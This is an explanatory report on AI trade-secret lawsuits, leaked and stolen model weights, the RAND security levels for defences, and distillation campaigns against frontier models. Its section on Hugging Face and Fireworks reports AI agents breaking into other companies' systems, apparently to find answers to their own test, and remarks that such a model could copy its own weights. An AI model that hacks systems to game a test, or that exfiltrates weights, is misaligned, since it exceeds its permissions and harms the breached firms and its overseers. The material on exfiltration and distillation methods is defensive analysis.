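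In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant the order Apple wanted (AppleInsider, *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets it seemingly admits*, 2026). OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed material and to have the contents of 14 employees' devices copied for examination (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). The judge's remark is better evidence for Apple than OpenAI's agreement is, because such an order normally requires a plaintiff to show that it will probably win. AppleInsider treats the agreement as close to an admission in its headline, though a company that has no stolen secrets loses nothing by promising not to use them.

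OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets*, 2026). It alleges that an employee who spent six months at OpenAI took documents about a new device and its hardware plans, and that Apple then rehired him. OpenAI wrote that, "given the timing", he may have joined to steal them. Apple denies using him to get OpenAI's information and says the counterclaims are meant to distract from its own suit. A similar inference from timing failed when xAI made it against OpenAI, and OpenAI will need evidence of what Apple did.

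OpenAI's other complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is that Apple encourages people to work on personal devices and accounts, then makes it difficult for them to separate work material from personal material when they leave. If OpenAI is right, many of the about 400 people who have moved there from Apple will have an old Apple file on a phone or laptop without having meant to take anything, so finding one would prove very little. Both sides' claims were still pending in early December 2026.

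### Scale AI and Palantir

Two smaller cases show how much depends on what employees did before leaving and what they had signed. In September 2025 Scale AI, which supplies developers with training data prepared by people, sued its competitor Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former Scale employee who had joined Mercor. Scale alleged that Ling had taken more than 100 confidential documents and had pitched Mercor to one of Scale's largest customers while still employed at Scale. Mercor said that Ling had old documents in a personal cloud folder, that it had never opened them, and that it had offered to have him destroy them. Ling said he had not used them. The alleged pitch is more damaging than the documents because it would mean Ling was already working in Mercor's interest, and the customer could confirm or deny it.

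In October 2025 the data-analysis company Palantir filed a lawsuit in New York against Radha Jain, a co-founder of the AI start-up Percepta, and Joanna Cohen, an engineer there. It later added Percepta's chief executive, Hirsh Jain. All three had worked for Palantir, which accused them of breaking promises not to compete with it or recruit its staff. It also accused Cohen of sending herself confidential documents around the time she left. They denied stealing anything and said Palantir was trying to scare other employees out of leaving. New York courts can enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, so Palantir could win by proving that they broke their promises, without proving that anyone used a document. A California court would probably refuse to enforce the promise not to compete.

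Neither case seems to have produced a judgment on whether the documents helped the new employer.

### Judging one complaint

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Li is detailed enough to test sign by sign. It is still one side's account, and some of its allegations matter far more than others.

| Sign | What xAI alleges | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Copying before leaving | On 25 July 2025, three days before resigning, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage | Strong if the logs confirm it, though xAI gives neither a number of files nor a list |
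| Concealment | He deleted his browser history and system logs, and renamed and compressed the files | Strong for the deleted logs; people compress files every day |
| False statement | On 1 August he certified that he had returned everything | Depends on the copying |
| Admission | In mid-August, with his lawyer present, he wrote by hand that he had taken files and hidden it | Very strong |
| Conduct after discovery | He changed a key account's password on the day xAI demanded the files back, and his lawyer later said he did not remember it | Moderate; it suggests concealment, but he may have panicked |
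| Money | He sold about $7 million of xAI shares, and the last payment arrived on the day of the copying | Suspicion only; xAI itself arranged the sales |
| New job | He had accepted an offer from OpenAI | Suspicion only; changing jobs is lawful |
| Request from the new employer | None | None |
| Use by the new employer | The files "could" save OpenAI and others billions of dollars | None; this is a prediction |

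The admission is the strongest evidence against Li, because people seldom confess to something this serious with a lawyer present unless it is at least partly true. The copying and the deleted logs would still make a respectable case without the admission, but the share sale adds almost nothing.

However, xAI only paraphrases the handwritten statement, and the exact wording matters because Li could have admitted taking files without conceding that they were trade secrets. xAI describes the secrets only as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with features superior to ChatGPT's, which would fit almost anything an AI engineer works on. Its later claim that he took Grok's whole source code is much more specific.

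Li has not fully told his side. According to Beck Reed Riden, he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, and his lawyers argued that xAI's questions would help prosecutors build a criminal case. Judge Lin ruled that Li must attend questioning but could refuse to answer individual questions. A civil court may hold his silence against him, but innocent people under investigation also stay silent on their lawyers' advice.

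The complaint supports only suspicion of OpenAI. Nothing in the table shows that anyone at OpenAI asked for the files, received them or knew Li had them. The dates also help the company a little. OpenAI says it offered Li a job on 28 July, three days after the alleged copying, so the offer itself could not have prompted him to copy the files, although he may have discussed the job earlier.

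## Leaked and stolen model weights

By early December 2026, no government or AI developer had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. The best-known account of such a theft is the fictional one in the scenario *AI 2027*. Model weights did leak in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and each time somebody posted them online for anyone to download.

### The record, developer by developer

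| Developer and models | Closest publicly known event | Did anyone take weights? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT) | A hacker copied staff discussions in 2023 | No; the hacker did not reach the systems that store models |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Contractors got hold of a key in 2026 and used a restricted model | No, according to Anthropic |
| Google (Gemini) | Linwei Ding copied documents about chips and data centres | Prosecutors did not accuse him of it |
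| xAI (Grok) | xAI accuses a former engineer of taking its source code | The known accusations concern code and documents |
| Meta (LLaMA) | A leak in March 2023 | Yes; nobody has shown that a state was involved |
| Mistral ("Miqu") | A leak in January 2024 | Yes; someone at a customer posted them |

The leaks at Meta and Mistral became public because whoever had the files published them. An intelligence service would keep the files secret. If it ran the model on its own computers, the developer would still have the original and might never notice the copy.

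The lack of reported thefts is good evidence that none occurred only if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that some state has stolen frontier weights. Hearing of no thefts should lower that estimate to about 26% if one in five such thefts becomes public, and to about 8% if four in five do. The lower rate of disclosure seems more realistic, because neither the thief nor the victim gains much from disclosing a theft, and California's law does not require the victim to report one that injures nobody. Anthropic (2026) has proposed rules that count unauthorised copying of weights as a "critical safety incident" in its own right.

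American agencies accuse Chinese companies of collecting millions of answers from American models. This is some evidence against a secret theft of the weights, because companies that already had them would have a more direct way to learn from the models. But an intelligence service might have stolen a model without sharing it with those companies.

Foreign states are interested in American AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reported that a China-aligned group had impersonated a former White House official and an Anthropic employee. The security firm Proofpoint said the group wanted the logins of AI policy experts, who would rarely have access to weights. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, which could pick up conversations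 about research but could not copy a model.

### Three leaks

NovelAI, a small American company, sells AI-generated stories and anime-style pictures. It launched its picture generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, someone broke into the online accounts where it kept its code. By the next day, people were sharing more than 50 gigabytes of its code and models over BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers and so has no central server to shut down.

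NovelAI confirmed the break-in but could not get the files back. Each model was only a few gigabytes and ran on a gaming computer, so people could soon make similar pictures at home without paying for a subscription. NovelAI had built its generator on Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had published openly. Stability AI accused the developer of a popular free image-making program of using the leaked code, which he denied, and banned him from its chat server. Hobbyists blended the leaked weights into new models, and many of the following year's free anime models descended from the leaked weights. NovelAI stayed in business and released better versions of its generator.

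The weights of Meta's LLaMA language models leaked after the company had shared them with many people. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. It sent them to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights, more than 200 gigabytes, on the anonymous message board 4chan. Another user then suggested adding the link to Meta's official page for the model to save the company bandwidth. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who needed no hacking skill because the weights were available through an approved application or from someone who had one.

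Meta continued to give researchers access and defended its approach as a balance between openness and responsibility. It also sent copyright notices to websites that offered copies or download tools. Some of these were taken down, but people kept sharing the files over BitTorrent. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, published llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. It stayed in use longer than the model and became a standard way to run open-weight models at home.

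In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had assessed the risk of misuse. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed most companies to use it commercially. The leak may have made that decision easier, but Meta had often published its research models before and might have published this one anyway. Meta also benefited from the leak. In an internal memo that leaked in May, a Google engineer called Meta the clear winner because outsiders were improving its model for free.

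The third leak began on 28 January 2024, when a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face without naming its developer. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model Mistral offered only through its paid service. Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He described the file as a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2.

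A watermark can help an owner prove where a copy came from, but it cannot undo the leak. Mensch did not demand that the uploader remove the file, and suggested on the file's download page that the uploader might credit Mistral. Hobbyists built their own versions of the model, but companies had reason to avoid it because it had no licence. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, which was at least as good and was licensed, so the leaked model was at its most useful for less than three months.

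Meta and Mistral had given their weights to outsiders and relied on them not to share the files, so better protection against hackers would not have prevented those leaks. It might have prevented the theft of NovelAI's files.

### Why weights are an unusual target

In the spring of 2026, a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and ended it within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the contractors had copied the weights instead, Anthropic could not have cut off their use of the model.

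Weights are also compact for something so expensive to make. The size of the file is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up:

- One trillion parameters at one byte each make one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.
- At 1 gigabit per second, a fast office connection, copying the file takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
- At 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days.

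Developers sometimes store each parameter in half a byte to save memory, which halves all these figures but may make the model slightly worse.

The transfer speed matters because the developer can limit it. A 750-word answer takes up about five kilobytes, so a terabyte equals about 200 million such answers. A server that answers questions in text normally sends far less data than its connection could carry, so the developer can cap its outgoing traffic and investigate anything unusual. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, copying a terabyte would take about three months. During that time the developer would have many chances to notice, and the model would lose some of its value. A cap does not stop an insider from copying the weights onto a portable drive, since a terabyte fits on one smaller than a phone.

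To run the copy at a useful speed, the thief needs enough fast memory to hold the whole file, plus some for the calculations. Nvidia's H200, an AI chip from 2024, has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, barely enough for a one-terabyte model. Two such servers, bought or rented, would be enough for a small team. Serving millions of customers would take many thousands of chips.

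The thief also needs software that fits the model's architecture. Free programs already run very large open-weight models, and an engineer could adapt one. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and people outside the company were soon running it on their own servers. For a state or a large company, running a stolen model would probably be easier than stealing it.

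Most criminals don't need to steal model weights, because they can hijack a company's paid account instead. Greig reported that fraudulent charges at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access.

### The break-ins at Hugging Face and Fireworks

Companies other than developers also hold model weights. Hugging Face stores models for their owners, and Fireworks runs models for other businesses. Intruders got into both companies in 2026.

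OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in July. The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026) reported that two models were involved, and Reuters identified one as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*, Hugging Face had detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated.

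The agents were apparently looking for the answers to their test, and no public account seems to list weights among the material they took. Anyone can download many of the weights on Hugging Face, so copying those would not be theft. A thief would be more interested in the private models that customers store there, and in credentials for other systems.

Reuters reported that OpenAI's agent also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, a New York company that rents out computing power. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached the systems of three companies. In principle, a model with such skills could also copy weights, including its own.

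Ordinary criminals broke into Fireworks in two separate attacks. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October, and investigators later attributed it to a well-known group that hacks for money. The group stole account and billing information, along with credentials that people and programs use to log in. On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used that access to reach the machines and run their own program. They gained access to internal data, invoices, payment histories, datasets and "other AI-related data".

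Fireworks did not mention weights in either case, but the "other AI-related data" in its notice could include the weights of models that customers had adapted for their own use. The weights of the leading closed models were probably not at risk, because their developers do not normally give them to companies like Fireworks.

One affected customer was Notion, which makes software for organising notes and documents. It used Fireworks to run open-weight models, which anyone can download, so it had more reason to worry about theft of its customers' data than of the models. Notion learned of the incident on 2 November, disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted the data it had there. On 6 November Fireworks warned it that intruders might have accessed customer data. Notion could do little to prevent the second attack, which began at its supplier's supplier. Frontier developers face a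 similar problem when they run their models in other companies' data centres.

### A yardstick for defences

RAND's 2024 study gives developers a way to check how well they protect their weights. It describes 38 kinds of attack and sorts them into nine groups:

- running unauthorised software on the developer's systems;
- using stolen or guessed credentials;
- undermining the system that decides who may open what;
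- going around the main defences altogether;
- attacks that exploit features of AI models;
- reaching data or networks in unusual ways;
- entering buildings or tampering with machines;
- attacking suppliers;
- recruiting, deceiving or pressuring people.

The list is useful because an attacker needs only one way in. A bribed engineer with access to the file can get around strong encryption, and an attacker can exploit a hidden weakness in a supplier's software even if staff are carefully vetted.

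RAND also divides attackers into five classes by skill and resources. A developer reaches a security level if it could probably stop an attacker of the matching class.

| Security level | Attacker the developer could probably stop | Rough resources behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
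| 3 | A cybercrime gang, or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on an operation they treat as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A developer at level 3 might still keep out a state that made only a modest effort, but it should not count on it. The levels are expert judgements, since nobody can test a company against a real operation with a thousand people. The resource figures in the table also date from 2024. Now that AI agents can break into companies without human help, an attack that once needed ten professionals may need fewer, so defences that met level 3 in 2024 may no longer do so.

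RAND advised developers to keep fewer copies of their weights, give fewer people access to them, strengthen the software through which staff and customers use the model, and pay outsiders to try to break in. It thought level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Where the leading developers stand

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection for its weights, under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. This level is part of Anthropic's own scale and is distinct from RAND's level 3, although both address similar attackers. The company said the security measures protected weights against non-state attackers, and that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect".

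Other assessments that year also treated states as the main threat. In April 2025 Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises governments on AI risks, warned that China could sabotage leading American data centres or steal models from them. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale to recommend that developers strengthen security as models become more dangerous. These recommendations are not evidence that Google had reached the recommended levels itself.

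*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post, summarises the company's 186-page risk report. Anthropic's protections cover attacks by criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders are "out of scope", as are state attackers who chain together software flaws that nobody else knows about. The company wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could meet a standard that covered these attackers. Anthropic does not claim it could stop such attacks, though not all of them would necessarily succeed.

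The report lists ten safeguards, including limits on outgoing traffic, two-person approval for access to weights, physical security keys for logging in, and hourly identity checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version and did not say which six. It had good reason not to publish its weaknesses, but without the caveats outsiders can check little more than whether the safeguards are sensible.

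Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse, for three reasons. It is adding computers at several providers, some better protected than others. Attackers' tools are improving faster than its defences. And as developers check customers more closely and make their models' answers less useful for training rival models, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. This last reason is plausible for a state that wants the best model immediately, but a company that can wait a few months for a comparable open-weight model has less reason to take the risk.

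On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not independently verify the report. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

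This is a fair objection to the exact grade, since outside reviewers cannot see who accesses the weights or how quickly staff respond to an alarm. It is a much weaker answer to the charge that the company is vulnerable to states, because Anthropic had conceded this in August. OpenAI's position is harder to judge from public evidence. OpenAI told the Financial Times in November that it treated protecting its technology "as a matter of national importance", but this statement of intent does not show which attackers it could stop.

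Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that she said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive material. These changes could slow the development of new models. Researchers work with weights every day, and customers reach the models over the internet, so a developer cannot simply keep the weights in offline storage.

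Neither company would easily accept that delay while its rivals carried on as before. This is the best argument for the view of Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A common rule would slow American competitors equally, but it would not slow foreign ones. Rosen also wants the government to share secret threat assessments and specialist expertise with the companies, which would help them without requiring a new law. The case for acting became stronger in the same week, when the National Security Agency warned that discoveries at leading AI companies threatened widely used encryption. A thief who took the right model might be able to use it to repeat those discoveries, and research notes describing them could be even more useful.

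Some AI companies have recently tightened staff and building security. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and added turnstiles and closed-off areas to its offices, and Meta requires even senior vice-presidents to get approval before entering the building that houses its most advanced AI laboratory, according to Constantin. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its staff. Before its stock-market listing in November, it warned investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that foreign states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined.

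## Copying a model through its answers

Even when a model's weights are secure, a customer can save its answers and use them to train another model, which is called distillation. Anthropic alone has attributed more than 200 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese companies engaged in distillation. The law on this is unsettled, but much of the dispute is about who sent the questions, how many they sent, and what they did with the answers.

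### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model in training the student. The work has four steps.

1. Choose the prompts. The distiller writes or collects questions in an area where the student is weak, such as fixing bugs in large programs.
2. Collect the teacher's answers, with the chain of thought if the teacher reveals it.
3. Filter them. The distiller throws out answers that are wrong, repetitive or incomplete. It can test a program by running it, and it may ask another model to grade an essay.
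4. Train the student to produce the remaining answers when it sees the prompts.

In the last step the student learns one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Let cₜ stand for the prompt plus the part of the answer that comes before position t. Let T(v | cₜ) be the probability the teacher gives to token v at that point, and S(v | cₜ) the student's. If the distiller can see the teacher's probabilities, training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

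L = − Σₜ Σᵥ T(v | cₜ) · log S(v | cₜ)

The formula multiplies the logarithm of the student's probability for each possible token by the teacher's probability for that token, adds up these products over the whole answer and reverses the sign. The result is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Commercial services usually return only text. The distiller then knows which token yₜ the teacher wrote at each position, but not how likely the alternatives were, and training minimises a simpler sum:

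L = − Σₜ log S(yₜ | cₜ)

This sum is small if the student gives a high probability to the tokens the teacher actually wrote.

Suppose that after "The vet examined the", the teacher gives 60% to "cat", 30% to "dog" and 10% to "horse", while the student gives 50%, 25% and 25%. With natural logarithms, the first sum is 0.97, and it would fall to 0.90 if the student matched the teacher exactly. If the teacher writes "cat", the second sum is 0.69. Training on that answer makes the student more likely to write "cat" but doesn't teach it that "dog" was more likely than "horse". Over many answers, the teacher would write "dog" three times as often as "horse", and the second sum would also average 0.97. The student can therefore learn the same thing from text alone, but it needs more answers. Training on text also works when the two models divide words into tokens differently.

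Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the version with probabilities in 2015, as a way to transfer a large model's skill to a small one. In March 2023 Stanford researchers used the text-only version to train Meta's smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Generating the examples cost less than $500. They released the result, Alpaca, for research only, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its answers to build competing models.

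A distiller can also have the teacher grade several of the student's answers, then train the student to give more answers like those that earned high grades. This is not quite copying, because the student is not trained on the teacher's own answers, but developers include it in their accusations.

None of these methods recovers the teacher's weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes a different attack that recovered some weights through a public interface. For less than $20, the researchers obtained the last layer of two small OpenAI models. That layer turns a short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as the list has entries. By comparing scores from many prompts, the researchers worked out the length of the list and then the layer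 itself, up to a change of coordinates. The method could reach only that layer, and OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces in response.

### The first accusations

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but it did not publish its logs. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

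DeepSeek gave its fullest response that September, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained answers written by OpenAI's models. That would explain why an earlier DeepSeek model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, so this is poor evidence of distillation. OpenAI also hid its reasoning model's full chain of thought at the time, which makes DeepSeek's denial about reasoning more believable. The denial is less informative about whether DeepSeek copied ordinary answers, and it does not cover anything DeepSeek collected later.

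OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness at a committee hearing in April, quoted the memo as accusing Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". According to Just Security, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had written code to query American models automatically and had used third-party routers to get around its access restrictions. The routers are more suspicious than the code, because they hid where the requests came from, while almost every business customer writes some code to query models. Google also reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, a website on law and security.

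The most detailed accusation that month was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three laboratories: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). DeepSeek was the most famous of the three but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers and to rewrite replies about dissidents and party leaders so that they would be safe under Chinese censorship.

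Anthropic used several kinds of evidence to identify who was behind the accounts. It compared network addresses and payment methods, and some other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Request metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. That timing would be weak evidence by itself. The match with named staff is much stronger evidence, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of it.

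### What 16 million exchanges amount to

Anthropic did not give the length of the answers. If each had 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, the February figures would work out as follows:

- 16 million exchanges × 2,000 tokens = 32 billion tokens.
- At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $480,000.
- 16 million exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts = about 670 exchanges per account.

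Half a million dollars is a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. The actual cost may have been higher, because customers also pay for the text they send, and a request about a large program can be far longer than the answer. It may also have been lower, because distillers can share subscriptions or use stolen payment cards.

Spread over three months, 670 exchanges is about seven a day, which is normal for an office worker. The prompts can look normal too. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, as thousands of honest customers might. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

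Laboratories often reach Claude through resellers. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore has to separate a laboratory's requests from the others before it can count them, and it has not published how it does this or how often it makes mistakes.

### The September threat report

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models, of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gave its size as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which accused seven Chinese companies, had raised the figure to over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

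The two totals for Alibaba are compatible if the campaign kept growing. Even if all of the first 28.8 million exchanges took place after 1 May, the other 122 million would average about 2.2 million a day over the next eight weeks, below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reported. At that peak, more than 3,500 accounts were each sending up to about 850 requests a day. Nobody types that many by hand, but someone using a program that writes software could send them without intending to distill the model.

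According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, then used the results to train three versions of Qwen. A developer cannot normally see what a rival does with its model's answers. Anthropic may have seen more than usual in these cases because, by its account, the companies also used Claude for their own engineering, which meant showing it some of their code. It says Alibaba used Claude to build systems for developing models, and SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and monitor training runs.

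The report also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own, while saving exchanges for training. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. DeepSeek selected customers who were using certain programming tools. In the relayed material, Anthropic found working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from Chengdu that it believes a user linked to the Chinese army had uploaded. The customers probably did not know that an American company was receiving their data.

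Such details show that Anthropic read the contents of the requests as well as the addresses they came from. They do not by themselves rule out a middleman who sold access to Moonshot's model, Kimi, but secretly supplied Claude instead. Anthropic attributes the relay to Moonshot itself with high confidence, and Moonshot could best rebut this with its own server records.

The counts also include exchanges that gave the companies no new answers to copy. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, sent over 3 million requests in ten days in June, most of them to have Claude clean up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. The counts include relayed customer requests too, even if nobody used them for training. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much training data each company obtained. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a distiller can gain significantly from fewer exchanges than these campaigns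 collected.

The table compares the September report with Anthropic's accusation in February and with the advisory that three US security agencies published on 8 September.

| Company | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, September | US agencies, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million exchanges, May–July | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May–July | Distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok from mid-2025 |
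| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok from late 2024 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; ran a reselling service through a shell company | Distilled Claude and Gemini in late 2025 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude by mid-2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Not named |
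| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors | Not named |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | Distilled Claude and GPT in late 2025 and early 2026 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to who was most active. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day over three months, and DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 a day over two weeks. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's, although its total was only a twelfth as large. Those two weeks may have been unusually busy for DeepSeek.

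Two of the companies could collect Claude's answers from other people's conversations. SenseTime bought records of such conversations from vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services between the users and Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reselling service under a shell company that hid MiniMax's involvement. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect conversations. That is plausible, but a company might also sell access to American models in China because people there will pay for it.

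### Checking the agencies' advisory

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency), makes the broadest accusations. It names six companies and dozens of American models, but includes no logs, account records or other evidence that a reader could check.

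Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report. This is some corroboration, though perhaps weak, because the agencies may have relied partly on information from Anthropic. They must also have had other sources, since Anthropic cannot see activity on OpenAI's, Google's or xAI's servers.

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, the general-purpose model on which R1 is based. Outsiders can check this timeline against public release dates, which make it impossible as written.

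| Date | American models on the advisory's list | DeepSeek's releases |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February–March 2025 | Claude 3.7 | Updated V3 |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Updated R1 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp, an experimental version |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

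The original R1 could not have learned from GPT-5, which came out more than six months later, or from any of the Claude models on the list. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time. The advisory also lists a "GPT-4 Mini" and a "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI never used for its products. The first may be GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, and the second is probably GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025.

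Later versions explain part of the problem. If the agencies meant the whole R1 and V3 families, answers from Claude 3.7 could have gone into the updated R1 of May 2025, and answers from GPT-5 into V3.2. DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on the same day as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Sonnet's answers could have reached only the final V3.2 in December. The dates still conflict. GPT-5 came out in early August, which could loosely count as mid-2025, but Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, so either the period or the list is wrong.

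The most likely explanation is careless drafting, perhaps by someone who merged several intelligence reports under one heading. The list would make sense for a campaign that continued into late 2025, so the mistake does not clear DeepSeek. But the advisory is not reliable evidence that DeepSeek built the original R1 from these twelve models. An error this easy to find by comparing dates is also a reason to be careful with the advisory's claims that outsiders cannot check.

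Two entries under Moonshot raise similar doubts. One is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025. Its licence allows almost any use, including training other models, so Moonshot did nothing wrong if it distilled it. The other is Claude Fable 5, from which the agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it described was by Zhipu, which gave up. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though the agencies may have known about conversations that Moonshot bought elsewhere.

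The advisory's largest claims are inferences. The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. But the number of questions a company asks does not show how much of its model's ability came from the answers. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, though they do not allege that it ordered them.

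China responded by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). The state-run Global Times had earlier dismissed Anthropic's claims against a Chinese firm as lacking substance. Neither response addresses the account records. The accused companies could answer many of the 2026 allegations by showing where their training data came from, but none seems to have done so. American developers rarely disclose their training data either.

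### Defences

Developers now look for suspicious accounts, make their models' answers less useful for training, and withhold the most valuable part of those answers.

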